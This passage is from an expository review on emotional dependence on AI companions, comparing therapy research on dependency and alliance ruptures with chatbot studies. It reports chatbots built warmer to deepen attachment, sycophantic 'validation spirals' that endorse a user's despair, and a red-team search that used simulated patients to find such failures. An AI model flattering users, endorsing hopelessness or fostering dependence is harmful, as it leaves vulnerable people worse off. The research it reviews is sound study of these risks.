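Some clinicians, including the psychiatrists Berk and Parker, think that "some degree of dependence is necessary" for the healing parts of a therapeutic relationship to do any good (quoted in Geurtzen and colleagues). For example, a patient with panic attacks may never get on a crowded bus without relying on the therapist's judgment that it will help. Dependent patients may also be more open to a therapist's suggestions. Bowlby's idea of a secure base supports the same conclusion, since a person who is sure of someone's support feels safe enough to take risks.

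Berk and Parker also warned that dependence can undermine patients' mastery of their own lives, and that this effect can start early and grow during therapy. A therapist therefore has to allow enough dependence for the patient to try things, and then reduce it.

*Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* (Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021) followed 100 people with depression through an eight-week day programme in Lübeck, Germany. They completed the Care Dependency Questionnaire every two weeks and a depression questionnaire every week. In the main analysis, only the subscale for lack of perceived alternatives was associated with worse depression. A patient who scored one point higher on that seven-point subscale scored about 0.44 points higher on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. Need for contact and submissive dependency were not reliably linked to depression.

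That is a small effect, and it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Glanert and colleagues added 75 patients from an earlier round of the programme, all three subscales were associated with worse depression. They also cite a second study by Geurtzen's group, which found no link between dependency and outcome among students in clinical training. The students had much lower dependency scores than the patients, which may explain the lack of a link. The analysis of the Lübeck patients also can't show whether feeling trapped made people more depressed or whether depression, which commonly involves hopelessness, made other options look hopeless.

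Dependency fell during the eight weeks. The drop was largest for the lack of perceived alternatives (0.70 standard deviations) and smallest for need for contact (0.33). So patients came to see other ways of coping but still rather wanted to see their therapist. Dependency did not differ reliably between patients whose therapists worked closely with the emotions in their relationship and those whose therapists kept more distance. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the therapy. Patients may have become less dependent simply because they felt better.

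Still, several features of such a programme encourage independence. Patients know when it ends, they practise skills to use without the therapist, and staff work to get them home. AI companions usually have none of these features, and the companies that own them have little financial reason to add them. If anything makes users less dependent on a companion, it is likely to be something outside its design, such as a new friend or a subscription fee. Boredom is another possibility, which an experiment from the UK partly tested.

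Many users would object to the word "weaning", since nobody weans people off their friends. A widower who talks to a companion each evening may want to do so for the rest of his life. The argument for reducing dependency in therapy rests partly on the purpose of treatment, which is to help people manage without it. That argument applies to companions only to the extent that dependency on them is harmful.

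### An experiment with warmer and cooler chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot based on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, tried to build a relationship. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that they could add to or subtract from the model's numbers partway through. Adding it made the replies warmer, with jokes, simulated feelings, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user, while subtracting it made them cool and formal.

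They made five versions this way, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Users can often persuade a chatbot to drop written instructions such as "be friendly", but the steered versions kept their style in tests with simulated requests to change it.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to match the population in age, sex and race. (AISI's figures on emotional use of AI come from these people, before the experiment began.) For four weeks in spring 2025, each participant talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned which version each participant got, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who began, 1,820 completed the final session.

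Kirk and colleagues wanted to separate "liking" (how pleasant something is) from "wanting" (the urge to have more of it). The two usually go together, but in some addictions people want a thing more while enjoying it less.

Participants liked the two warm versions more, but the gap shrank over time. In the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell slightly, by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in all, while ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19 points per session. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the cool versions, which didn't act like a friend. On average, participants found the warm and cool versions equally helpful throughout.

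The researchers measured wanting by asking participants every Friday to rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Those with warm versions scored about 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose in all groups by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. But the feeling that the chatbot understood them fell, also faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had talked to a warm version also scored about 6 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

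Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week. The same statement meant something different on the last Friday, when the chatbot was gone for good, than on earlier Fridays, when it would be back on Monday. That could explain much of the overall rise, but it is a less convincing explanation for the difference between warm and cool versions, because everyone faced the same ending.

The researchers also gave participants the option of staying on, in their own time, to say goodbye. Forty-four per cent did, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot in only one session. However, people who used warm versions of the chatbot were not reliably more likely to say goodbye than people who used cool ones. This was the only test of behaviour, and it gives less support than the questionnaires do to the idea that warmth creates attachment.

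Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23%, wanting rose as liking fell, which the researchers describe as showing signals of dependency. Ordinary fluctuations in ratings would put a fair number of people in this group, since two trends that can each rise or fall make only four groups. Comparing versions is more informative because chance affects them all. About one more person fell into the dependency group for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cool one, or one more for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters.

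The effects on attachment peaked at a strength of +0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period, and the typical 2025 model matched a strength of about +0.28. Developers often train models on which of two replies people prefer in a short exchange. The experiment suggests that this method overstates how much people will like the warmer reply a month later.

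Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had almost no effect on how much they liked it and little effect on how attached they became. A month of ten-minute chats may be too short for memory to matter, and it might matter more to someone who has used a companion for two years.

#### Mood and mental health

The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also faded over the month. Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The warm versions had no detectable effect on either score compared with the cool versions. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error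 from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. Warmth is therefore very unlikely to cause the average person a large benefit or harm over one month.

The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who argued about policy. Compared with people in the one-session study, the personal group was no worse off, while the policy group had improved. This looks more like a missed benefit than harm, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

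This experiment is good evidence that a company can increase users' sadness at parting, and their wish to continue, by making a chatbot moderately warmer. It also gives little reason to expect boredom to make people stop, because enjoyment can fade while the wish to continue grows. However, the warm versions were also more sycophantic, so some of the effect may come from flattery. The participants were paid members of the public who had not chosen their chatbot. Someone who chose a companion out of loneliness might benefit more than they did, or become more dependent.

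Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation. They measured comfort only indirectly, by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems between sessions. They did not test whether the chatbot was a secure base, so even this large experiment shows only some parts of an attachment as Bowlby defined it.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

If closeness and missing someone are normal, researchers need another way to tell when reliance on a companion has gone too far. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy that separates emotional reliance, overreliance and relational harm. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for support and help with feelings, which they do not consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing". Relational harm is the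 result, such as lost confidence, distress or withdrawal from other people. They list 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm.

The researchers then read conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, leaving out transcripts that were purely fictional roleplay. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the 114 conversations, and at least one harm in 10.5%. Five of the 114 conversations contained 61% of the user messages that the researchers had marked.

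The two most common behaviours counted in the 63.2% were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, so the figure is not the share of users who rely too much on one. The researchers gave one user the second label for asking a character about its life as a spy. Behaviours that most people would find worrying were rare. Users claimed an exclusive tie in five conversations and suggested in five that they had no need to talk to others. The researchers marked compulsive return once.

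Some of the overlap between overreliance and harm follows from the definitions, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and the list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence". The researchers could also count only harms that showed up in the chat, so the figure for harm may miss a user who has stopped answering her friends' calls but never mentions it.

The conversations that contained harm often contained benefits too. One woman told her companion that it had helped to keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Another user, whose relationship was in trouble, was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. The companion may have revealed her loneliness without causing it. A third was grateful to a companion that had encouraged her to seek human support, though she could not afford a therapist.

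Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies respond in proportion to the behavior they see. If a user keeps handing decisions to a companion, the companion could ask for the user's view before giving advice. If a user seems to be dropping other people, it could encourage them to get back in touch. This is the closest anyone has come to proposing a way to wean users off companions, and it resembles what a decent therapist does. It would also require companies to monitor very private conversations for signs of weakness, and they could misuse what they find to keep people chatting.

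The technology is not ready for that in any case. The researchers tested whether language models could spot the 14 behaviours, and at least one set-up did well on 12 of them. Every set-up failed on the other two, compulsive return and having no need for others, partly because there were so few examples. Those two are among the clearest signs that a companion is displacing the rest of someone's life. They are also hard to see in a short record, and half of the chat histories with usable dates covered less than three hours. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is studying court documents and simulated users because unhealthy attachments can develop gradually and real conversations are usually private.

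### One user on the three subscales

The Care Dependency Questionnaire can make the difference between reliance and harm more concrete. Suppose a nurse on night shifts talks to her AI companion every morning after work, and fills in the questionnaire with "companion" in place of "therapist". She answers 6, 7, 6 and 5 on the four items about contact, an average of 6.0, which means she would miss it badly. But she makes her own decisions, so her average for submissive dependency is 2.0. She also thinks she could cope without the companion because she has a sister and a couple of friends at work, so her average for lack of perceived alternatives is also 2.0.

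Two years later she fills it in again. The first column of figures gives Geurtzen and colleagues' outpatient averages for rough comparison.

| Subscale | Outpatients | Nurse at first | Nurse two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive dependency | 4.05 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Need for contact | 4.31 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Lack of perceived alternatives | 4.19 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Her need for contact was well above the patients' average from the start and has not changed, but she has begun to let the companion make decisions for her and to believe that nothing else would help. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, she has moved from reliance towards overreliance. A friend who judged by how much she would miss the companion would have worried too early, or would see nothing new to worry about now.

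The later scores still don't prove harm. To establish that, someone would have to find out what has happened in her life. If she turned down a day job because the companion advised against it, or stopped ringing her sister because the conversations seemed dull by comparison, that would be harm. The second case would also be an example of the derogation effect. But if her sister has died and her friends have moved away, a 5 for lack of alternatives is accurate, and taking the companion away would leave her with less support than she has now.

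## Ruptures and repair in conversation

People who confide in someone regularly will sooner or later feel misunderstood, ignored or pushed. When this happens in therapy, researchers call it a rupture. *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World* (Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag, 2022) uses Bordin's account of the alliance to define a rupture as a disagreement between client and therapist about goals or tasks, or a deterioration in their bond. A rupture can be as small as a change of subject.

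In a withdrawal rupture, one person moves away from the other or from the work. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) includes a session excerpt in which a therapist asks a 16-year-old what has happened, and the patient says "I do not know" and goes quiet. Withdrawal can also look like cooperation. A client who thinks an exercise is pointless might say "Sure, I'll give it a go" and then not do it.

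In a confrontation rupture, one person moves against the other by criticising, blaming or trying to take control. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) describes a young woman who arrived excited about a Super Bowl half-time show in which M.I.A. had raised her middle finger. Her therapist hadn't heard about it, and she told him, "You just don't care about the things that matter… to me."

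Muran and his co-authors think that people who withdraw protect the relationship at the expense of their own wishes, while people who confront do the reverse. Therapists also withdraw and confront.

### How researchers find ruptures

The simplest way to detect ruptures is to have the client or the therapist fill in a questionnaire after a session about whether there was "any tension or problem, any misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement" between them. In studies that put this question to clients, 37% to 42% reported a rupture at some point. The method misses ruptures that people don't notice or don't want to admit. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* points out that clients may hide their dissatisfaction to please the therapist, and that anxious therapists may overlook the signs.

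Researchers can also look for sudden drops in alliance scores. Suppose a client's average WAI-SR ratings after four successive sessions are 4.5, 4.4, 3.6 and 4.5. Some researchers count any drop from the previous session, which gives two ruptures. Others require a drop of a full point, which gives none. Partly because these thresholds differ, the share of clients found to have ruptures ranges from 25% to 68% across studies. This method often misses withdrawals, and it misses quarrels that client and therapist settle before the session ends. Muran also asks whether clients' ratings measure alliance or compliance, since an early study of his found that friendly, submissive patients reported better alliances.

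Trained observers who watch recordings find far more ruptures. Using two coding systems, they found withdrawal in every session and confrontation in 43% to 91% of sessions. Coding takes a lot of time and money, so the samples are small. Observers may also record ruptures that neither person felt if they count every "I do not know". Of the observed ruptures, only confrontations coded with one of the two systems predicted how treatment turned out.

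Chatbot researchers have hardly used these methods. The Woebot and Wysa teams asked for alliance ratings once or twice, too seldom to detect a drop. Unlike most therapists, companies have transcripts of everything their users type. But a user who feels hurt can close the app, and the transcript won't show why.

### Ruptures, repair and recovery

Clients with more ruptures, or more intense ones, tend to do worse. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) pooled only studies that measured ruptures directly, with questionnaires about them or with observers. Across the four studies, which covered 301 clients, the correlation between ruptures and outcome was −.21. Ruptures therefore account for about 4% of the variation in how clients do, roughly half as much as the alliance does.

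This evidence is rather limited. Twelve of the 18 correlations in the analysis came from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable moods and relationships. In that study, ruptures late in treatment were associated with worse symptoms but better social functioning. Another 23 studies met all the other inclusion criteria but did not report the correlation, and their data might have changed the result.

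Repair is what the two people do to restore their collaboration and their bond. Catherine Eubanks, Muran and Jeremy Safran published a meta-analysis of repair in 2018, and their chapter *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) reports the same figures. Across 11 studies and 1,314 patients, those who repaired a rupture with their therapist did better than those with unrepaired ruptures. The correlation between repair and outcome was .29, with a confidence interval of .10 to .47.

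Babl and colleagues acknowledge that clients may quarrel with their therapists because they are getting worse. They also didn't test whether repair changes the link between ruptures and outcome. The two results therefore don't show that ruptures harm clients or that repair helps them recover.

Patients who repair a rupture may also have had milder problems from the start. Schenk and colleagues describe a study in which patients with more severe personality problems before treatment were less likely to show a pattern of rupture and repair. Many studies also count a repair whenever an alliance score falls and then recovers, but a client whose depression lifts might rate the therapist more highly again without the two having discussed any problem between them.

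The correlation between repair and outcome was .13 when researchers measured repair in early sessions and .38 when they measured it across the whole treatment. Schenk and colleagues find this encouraging because later sessions may depend less on the personality a patient arrived with. However, by later sessions, recovery has also had more time to improve the relationship, which could also explain the pattern.

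A stronger test is to train some therapists in repair and see whether their clients improve more. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* combines six such studies, with 276 trainees, and finds no clear effect. The correlation was .11, with a margin of error from −.09 to .30, so training could be useful or do nothing. Training seemed to work better when treatment was brief, when the training was closer to CBT, and when fewer patients had personality disorders.

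Muran, who helped to develop the training, calls the evidence mixed. *A 21st Century Principle-Based Training Approach to Psychotherapy* is more favourable and credits the training with better patient outcomes in six studies, though two of its authors are building an online version. In *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach*, Gumz, Kästner and colleagues (2025) have published the plan for a randomised trial at several centres with therapists who treat depression. That trial should be more informative.

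### How a therapist repairs a rupture

*Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) lists some core steps for repairing a rupture. The therapist must first notice the rupture. They then invite the client to discuss the problem, explore and validate the client's experience of it, and accept at least part of the responsibility. Afterwards, therapist and client may need to change what they are working on or how.

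The young woman's therapist did most of this. When he first tried to understand her anger, she cut him off with a "no!" After an anxious silence, he told her he was hesitant to say anything. He then noticed that she had gone from angry to withdrawn and asked about it. She was afraid he would reject her for being so forceful. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her, encouraged her to say more about the fear, and eventually came back to the disappointment. She told him he sometimes didn't take her seriously enough.

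That rupture was about the bond. When the disagreement is about a task, the therapist may have to renegotiate the task. Suppose a client hasn't filled in a thought record, a written log of upsetting thoughts, because he doesn't see the point. The therapist could explain its purpose better and see whether he agrees to try it. Or they could work out together what got in the way and design a log that makes more sense to him.

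These steps are sensible, but Boswell and colleagues say there is little precise evidence about which works for which kind of rupture. Repeated attempts at repair can also fail. *You can’t really have a relationship with them*, a case study of an adolescent who dropped out of therapy, counted an average of 21 repair attempts per session, most of them unsuccessful. The therapist tended to answer the adolescent's personal questions with replies such as "this is more about you than about me".

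### Who needs it

Some clients may need a great deal of this work and others almost none. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose that therapists decide at the start how much a client needs, based on how the client gets on with other people. In one interview they suggest, the client tells five stories about difficult exchanges with someone important to them.

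A client with satisfying relationships will probably have few ruptures with the therapist, and clearing up misunderstandings will usually repair them. Therapy can then focus on something else, such as the client's habits of thought. For a client whose distress comes largely from conflict with others, any exercise may turn into a struggle with the therapist. Repair may then be the treatment itself, because the client learns through repair that two people can want different things and work it out. Many people fall between the two and might need help with repair only at difficult moments, such as the end of therapy.

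This makes sense and could help explain why training has no clear effect on average. But Zilcha-Mano and Muran say nobody has tested their scheme directly. The training results don't obviously support it either, because training seemed to help less when more patients had personality disorders, and those patients should need repair most.

### What goes wrong with chatbots

An AI companion can hurt a user in many of the ways a therapist can, and in some that come from its software. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress people feel when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. One user posted on the social network RedNote about feeling "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted. In the terms of rupture research, this was a withdrawal, and it came just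 after the user had risked confiding in the chatbot.

Ni and Yang rely on reports from individual users and have no figures for how often this happens or how much harm it does. Ni also founded an organisation that works on AI and mental health. Still, it could happen in many conversations. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that is about a million people a week.

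Nobody in this debate thinks that chatbots should answer every request, but Ni and Yang object to how they refuse. Therapists can also pursue a reasonable goal in a way that causes conflict. *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders* describes a therapist who tried to get a suicidal patient to agree to a safety plan, at times sarcastically. The patient replied, "This is a contract I can't sign," and the argument got worse.

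Chatbots can also fail a user without refusing anything. To look for such failures without putting real patients at risk, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026), in *TherapyProbe*, had a language model play patients with various problems and attitudes to therapy. These simulated patients talked to three open-source mental health chatbots. A search program tried different moves for the patient, such as showing more distress or resisting advice, and followed up the ones that led to trouble. Another language model judged the conversations.

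When tested with direct statements about suicide, the chatbots offered suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. In longer conversations, the search found 67 distinct failures. Nineteen of these were "validation spirals", the most common type, in which a chatbot keeps endorsing a person's despair and offers no other way to see things. In one example, a simulated patient says that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot replies that it's understandable to feel that way. By the twelfth turn, the patient sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot calls the patient's exhaustion "valid".

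Only six of the 67 were alliance ruptures, which Chandra and colleagues define as small slights and changes of subject that gradually wear away trust. The search program earned twice as many points for finding a validation spiral as for finding a rupture, which steered it towards spirals, so the counts don't show that chatbots are three times as likely to agree too much as to offend. The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the model that judged them made a fair number of mistakes. Chandra and colleagues present their results as guidance for designers, not as proof of harm to real people. But three mental health practitioners who read a sample of the transcripts independently found the spirals concerning.

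The researchers also describe chatbots that misunderstand a user and carry on without acknowledging it. This is a particular risk when a companion has lost part of a user's history. For example, a man's companion might ask how his father is, although he told it in March that his father had died. A therapist would realise the mistake from the client's face, but the companion can't detect it until the man says something, and he may not want to explain his father's death again.

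A company can also route sensitive messages to a different model. The new model may handle a crisis better, but if nobody explains the sudden change of tone, the user may well think they said something wrong.

### A refusal, handled badly and then repaired

Suppose a woman whose husband has just moved out writes to Mara, her AI companion, at one in the morning. She says she can't stop crying and asks how many of her sleeping tablets would keep her asleep until Monday. Mara should not tell her. Mara replies, "I can't continue this conversation. If you are in crisis, please call 988", the American crisis line. The woman writes back, "Fine, forget it." Mara answers, "No problem! What would you like to chat about?"

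The refusal was right, but the woman has withdrawn, and nobody has found out whether she is in danger. A filter for alarming words will not flag "Fine, forget it."

In a better version, the companion treats that message as a sign of a rupture. It could reply, "I think I just shut you out, right after you told me how bad tonight is." Because she mentioned tablets, it should then ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. Chandra and colleagues recommend assessing risk before offering reassurance, though Ni and Yang's sample dialogue has no such question. If she says yes or doesn't answer, getting help from a crisis line or someone nearby matters more than repairing the rupture.

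Suppose she says no, she just doesn't want to feel anything for two days. The companion can then ask what it was like to get the refusal. If she says it was like ringing a friend and hearing a recording, the companion might reply, "That sounds lonely, especially tonight." This validates her reaction to the refusal but doesn't agree that her life is hopeless, because agreeing could start a validation spiral.

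Next, the companion accepts some of the responsibility. Ni and Yang suggest the line "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." This line is also accurate, since the company chose the limits.

Finally, the companion renegotiates the task. It still won't discuss doses for sleeping through the weekend, but it can suggest that she ask a pharmacist or nurse about the tablets, and offer to help her write to her sister now so that someone knows about tonight. Their task is now to get her through the night with some help, which they can both agree on.

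This looks much kinder, but it may not be safer. Ni and Yang want randomised trials of their approach that also check whether the gentler steps prolong dangerous conversations. A good repair could also make the woman more likely to turn to Mara next time instead of ringing her sister.

### Does an agreeable companion deprive people of practice?

Some clinicians worry more about how rarely companions disagree with users than about the refusals. In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Brünahl (2026) argues that progress in therapy depends on challenge and repair, and that current chatbots avoid both because their makers design them to please. He cites a comparison of written replies in which chatbots came across as more empathetic than human therapists, but the therapists more often explored unhelpful patterns and asked clarifying questions.

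The research on repair supports only part of this argument. It suggests that people do better after repaired ruptures than after unrepaired ones, but it is less clear whether they do better than people who had no rupture, which is the comparison that matters for an agreeable companion. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) describes the comparison group in the repair meta-analysis as patients with unresolved ruptures or none, and raises the possibility that a repaired rupture is better than no rupture. The meta-analysts' own chapter mentions only unrepaired ruptures. If the chapter is right, the result can't show that conflict is beneficial.

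Even if practice at conflict is valuable, using a companion deprives people of it only if they would otherwise have got it elsewhere. A woman who argues with her teenage sons every day loses little by having one smooth conversation. The worry is more serious for a man who has stopped seeing friends because he dreads falling out with them. By Zilcha-Mano and Muran's reasoning, working through conflict might be the treatment for someone like him. He is also likely to find an agreeable companion especially appealing. To find out whether companions make such people worse at handling disagreements, researchers would have to follow them over time and observe their real disagreements.

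He could also use the companion to practise. Trainee therapists rehearse difficult moments through role play, and a companion could play the friend who is annoyed about a missed birthday. That might give him the confidence to ring the real friend, or he might find rehearsing so much more comfortable that he never calls.

Making companions less agreeable would solve only part of the problem. Muran and colleagues trace ruptures to two people with different needs, each of whom has to make some room for the other. Learning to do this is a large part of getting along with people. A companion can be programmed to disagree about politics or say it is hurt, but its user never has to give up an evening for it.

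### Can a chatbot apologise?

Muran and colleagues say that repair "takes two" and that both people should share responsibility for it. A companion that apologizes may have no record of the apology by the following week. One could reasonably object that such an apology is only a polite sentence, and Chandra and colleagues largely agree. They think chatbots lack a real capacity for repair and advise designers not to simulate a process the chatbot can't complete. After a serious rupture, they would have the chatbot help the user find human support.

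The objection is weaker for small ruptures. Many repairs in therapy take only two turns, in which one person explains what they meant and the other understands. A companion can do this, and it is often all the user wants. This kind of repair depends more on the companion remembering the request than on its sincerity. A user who asks Mara to stop joking about her mother, for example, can judge the apology by whether the jokes stop.

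It is stronger for a rupture like the one over the half-time show. Muran reports that the therapist came to understand his patient more fully and that she came to see him differently. A note in a companion's memory might improve its replies, but it is doubtful that anyone has come to know the user better as a result.

A therapist who apologises for being abrupt can promise to be gentler next time and keep that promise. Mara can apologise for the message about the tablets, but the company, which was not part of the conversation, decides whether the same message will appear again.

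## When a companion's personality or model is changed

When a company rewrites a persona's instructions or replaces the underlying model, every later conversation may be different, whereas a refusal interrupts only one. The user may decide that the companion they knew is gone. The two best-studied cases are Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025.

### Two changes and their dates

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. Replika's parent company, Luka, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue. Luka tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, including adults who had paid for it.

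De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that companions that used to flirt back then began replying "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companions, including erotic role-play. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and according to Boles its ban on the app is still in force.

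OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. It reversed that decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying subscribers could soon choose GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave users 15 days' notice and did not reverse the decision.

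OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure is also little help in understanding users without a subscription, who had not got the model back.

Software developers kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, a paid connection that lets other programs use its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when this access ends too. Some users are still trying to save the model. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) on a proposal that OpenAI release the trained model for anyone to keep.

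### How close users feel, and how much they expect to mourn

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users on Reddit and found that they rated only family members as closer than their companion. The researchers asked how far users could count on their companion when things went wrong, how satisfied they were with the relationship, and which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best showed how close it was. All three measures gave the same result. But these users also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have had unusually few good relationships to compare their companion with.

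In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that they could never again interact with their companion, their pet, their favourite app and several other things. They rated how much they expected to mourn each loss, giving the companion 64 out of 100, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by losing a favourite app, so the companion's high rating for mourning suggests that they weren't just rating how useful it was.

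Both surveys probably overstate how attached the average user is. Replika's chief executive helped post the second one on the company's official forums, where the most enthusiastic users are likely to be. People can also be wrong about how they will feel.

### What users wrote when it happened

De Freitas and his colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones, Boles reports. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts about this kind of loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, using terms like "can't cope". The share of all users in such distress must be far smaller, because these percentages cover only posts about loss.

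The larger jump at Replika may reflect the app's focus on intimate relationships. Timing could also explain some of it, because ChatGPT's paying users got GPT-4o back within days, while the 30 days of Replika posts ended in early March, before Luka restored anything.

The 2024 preprint of the Replika analysis covered 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. De Freitas and colleagues found no similar rise in negative posts during the same period in 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023, so it is unlikely that the reaction was seasonal or that users complain this much about every update. However, the share of negative posts in the preprint rose from about 25% to 38%, roughly half the increase in the published paper, so the size of the effect depends on which posts researchers include and how they classify them.

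The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. In the whole collection, the number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and the number containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many people were evidently angry as customers, whether or not they were also grieving.

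People who post on a companion's forum are more committed than most users, and comparing posts before and after a change doesn't fully correct for this difference. Posts in the Replika forums rose from about 93 a day to 374. If many of the extra posts came from people who came only to complain, the negative share would rise even if the regulars felt much as before. De Freitas expects that the average person would also react, but less strongly than these users. Readers can now also compare his results with *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which covers disruptions across several platforms.

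### Why coldness matters more than a missing feature

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one after a change. Users can perceive this even if the companion's name, picture and all its saved memories are unchanged.

The idea comes from research on how people judge others' identity. In those studies, someone seemed more like a different person after a change in moral character or personality than after a change in memories or desires. Researchers found the same pattern when they asked about relatives with diseases such as dementia. A father who forgets his daughter's birthday but is still kind may seem more like himself than one who remembers it but has turned cruel.

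Moral character and warmth probably matter so much because they determine how someone treats others. If Mara, the companion from earlier examples, gets a new voice and a better memory for dates, her user still knows how she will respond when he tells her about a bad day. If she becomes curt, he can no longer count on the response that made him want to confide in her, even if the software has kept many facts about him.

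In one of their smaller studies, De Freitas and colleagues found that users thought a companion's identity changed more when it became cold or lost erotic role-play than when it lost its facial expressions. They did not test a change in moral character, such as a companion starting to lie. The evidence about moral character still comes from judgements about people.

In two larger experiments, researchers randomly assigned users of various companion apps to imagine one of several scenarios in which the company had updated their companion that day. In one experiment, with 320 users, the companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Some users in each group also read that they could go back to the original. In the other, with 302 users, the companion stayed the same, became better at understanding language, or became able to love hundreds of other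 users at once, as in the film *Her*.

| Imagined update | Average expected mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **Experiment with 320 users** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| Colder companion | 51 |
| Colder companion, with the option to go back | 39 |
| **Experiment with 302 users** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Better at understanding language | 21 |
| In love with over 600 other users | 40 |

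The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion, but only by about a quarter. It increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a change they hadn't noticed.

When the change was better language skills, users agreed that the companion had improved. Their ratings of identity discontinuity rose from 18 to 46, but they expected to mourn only slightly more. People can apparently feel that a companion is no longer quite the same without grieving much, as long as it treats them as well as before.

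These experiments are better evidence about cause than the Reddit posts, and the users did not come from a forum that was already upset. But they only imagined the updates. They were told that their companion now rejected them and then asked whether they would mourn, which made the change very hard to miss. A real update might be so gradual that some users never notice it.

### The protest over GPT-4o

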